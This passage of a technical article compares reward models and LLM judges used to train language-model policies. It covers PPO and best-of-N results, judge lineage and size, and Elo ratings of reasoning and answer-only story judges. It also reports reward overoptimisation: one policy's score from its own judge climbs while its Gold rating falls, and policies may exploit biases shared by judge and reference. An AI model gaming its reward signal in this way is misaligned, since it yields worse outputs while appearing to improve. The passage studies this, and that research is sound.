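The results may be flat partly because a model of this size can't learn much more from the Tülu prompts and preferences, whichever judge is used. A policy trained with DPO on the Tülu data scores 60.3, almost the same as the PPO policies. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, so a judge that would eventually ruin the policy can look as good as a more robust one if training stops at the right moment.

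Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicted policy quality better for best-of-N than for PPO, though the gap was smaller. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, each on data with a different share of reversed labels, and used each one in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the optimised policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Their reward models differed only in label noise, so the correlation could be lower for models that differ in more ways. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade team also notes that the reward model with the highest benchmark score did not always train the best policy.

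Choosing the right test pairs can make a judge's accuracy a better predictor of the policy's performance. Wen and colleagues got the highest correlations for PPO from pairs of a very good response and a middling one, while pairs of a middling response and a poor one worked better for best-of-N. During PPO, the policy soon stops writing poor responses, so a judge that can only recognise those provides little useful training signal after that.

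### Reward models from another lineage

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (last row of the table) were the most accurate of the 17 and the best at choosing among 16 responses. But the policies trained with them using PPO scored only 54.5 to 56.4, a gain of at most 2.3 points. The nine reward models from the policy's own lineage produced gains of about 6 points.

The two lineages are closely related, since both start from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The loss could be larger with a reward model from another family, such as Qwen. Malik and colleagues didn't test this because PPO is harder to set up when the reward model and the model being trained divide text into tokens differently.

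Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own backbone. This doesn't explain the loss well, because the same policy wrote all the responses in the best-of-16 test, where the Llama-based judges did best. Those judges can evidently recognise the policy's better responses at the start of training, so the loss must arise as the policy changes or from how their scores interact with PPO. If their scores have a narrower range, for example, the same penalty for moving away from the starting policy would restrict the policy more. The gap remained when the team repeated these runs with a penalty about a third smaller, but they tested only a small range.

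Mismatched prompts also did some harm. Two reward models had the right lineage but were trained only on Skywork's data, while PPO used Tülu's prompts. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5.

A developer who downloads the top reward model on a leaderboard may get a worse policy than one who trains an ordinary reward model starting from their own model. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the top model's training recipe instead of using its weights. A good training pipeline is easier to transfer than a good reward model.

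### Short-story judges that train policies

None of these PPO experiments included reasoning judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares reasoning judges trained with GRPO to answer-only judges trained with supervised fine-tuning, both on short stories. The reasoning judges agree more often with the 32B Gold model at every size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Each judge then trained a policy with *online DPO*. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online version, the current policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy learns from that choice before writing more. For a preferred story $y^+$ and a rejected story $y^-$, the loss is

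$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability of writing the story, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that of the frozen starting model, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The weight $\beta$, usually 0.02 here, controls how strongly the loss ties the policy to its starting point.

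Before training, the two ratios are equal and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred story then rises by 15 and the other story's falls by 5. The difference is 20, which $\beta$ scales to 0.4, and the loss falls to 0.51. If the judge had picked the wrong story, the same update would have made the worse story more likely.

The judge reads each pair in both orders, and the trainer drops the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. Two equally accurate judges can train a policy differently because they make mistakes on different stories and cause the trainer to drop different pairs.

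Every 10 steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and Gold compared them with stories from other policies and checkpoints. Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and 200 points about 76%. The table shows how far the best checkpoint trained by the answer-only judge was ahead of the best one trained by the reasoning judge:

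| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judges were less accurate but trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points over all eight. Only five of the leads are clearly above zero. The uncertainty intervals for these leads account only for the choice of comparisons and don't include how much the result would change if the team trained the policy again.

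Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, losing an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the others. One run shows the pattern Gao and colleagues described. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4B policy's rating by its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its Gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By then, an untrained reasoning judge of the same size had produced a slightly better policy, rated 542.

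Higher accuracy didn't always help within one training run either. Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with saved checkpoints of the 4B reasoning judge. The checkpoint from step 250, which agreed with Gold on 79.2% of pairs, trained a better policy than the one from step 300, which agreed on 82.3%. The most accurate checkpoint therefore isn't necessarily the best choice, but the comparison seems to rest on one policy per checkpoint, so step 250 may not be reliably better.

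Raychev and colleagues suggest that reasoning judges may learn arguments that fit the human-written stories in their training data but fail on the policy's stories. GRPO rewarded only the judges' verdicts. Under a similar reward, the HelpSteer3 judges discussed earlier gave reasons that matched the annotators' less and less. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method.

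### Larger judges and larger policies

Judge size had a more consistent effect. With a 4B policy and answer-only judges, the average Gold rating of the five best checkpoints was 1,467 for a 4B judge, 1,513 for an 8B judge and 1,630 for a 14B judge. Using a larger judge can therefore help even when the current one is already larger than the policy it trains. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one (1,488 against 1,437).

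Raychev and colleagues fitted a line to all 16 combinations of judge type, judge size and policy size:

| Change | Answer-only judges | Reasoning judges |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the judge's size | +136 Elo | +116 Elo |
| Doubling the policy's size | +176 Elo | +119 Elo |

By the same measure, switching from a reasoning judge to an answer-only one added 107 points on average, a little less than doubling the judge's size did.

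The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it uses six coefficients for 16 results. The team varied judge size only with a 4B policy, and policy size only with a 4B judge, so the results can't show whether an 8B policy would gain as much from a 14B judge.

Larger policies also peaked sooner when trained with a 4B reasoning judge. The 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4B policy at around step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found no such difference between policy sizes, but they measured distance from the starting model rather than training steps. A larger policy may cover the same distance in fewer steps.

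### A reference that is itself a judge

All these ratings depend on Gold, an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by supervised fine-tuning. The answer-only judges share its format, training method and model family, so they may share its biases too. A policy that exploits such a bias would get higher ratings from both its judge and Gold. Raychev and colleagues consider this possible and propose comparing Gold with the untuned model it came from, on both human stories and the policies' stories.

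A high Gold rating may not guarantee good writing. When a 4B answer-only judge trained a 4B policy, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint had the same opening line.

The team also used a different model, a 235B Qwen3, to compare stories from the best checkpoints in two of the eight settings. The policy trained by the answer-only judge won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. It won 17 of 40 with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges.

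Those results are well below what the Gold ratings imply. Leads of 135 and 269 points correspond to winning about 69% and 82% of the time, or roughly 60 wins in the 80 comparisons. Some shortfall is normal when two judges have different preferences. If the second model agreed with Gold on 70% of pairs, it would prefer the answer-only policy about 48 times, which is within the margin of error of the actual 42. The check doesn't rule out a real advantage for answer-only judges, but suggests that much of the lead in the Gold ratings reflects Gold's own preferences. The second model is also an answer-only Qwen3 judge, so a comparison by human readers would be a better test.
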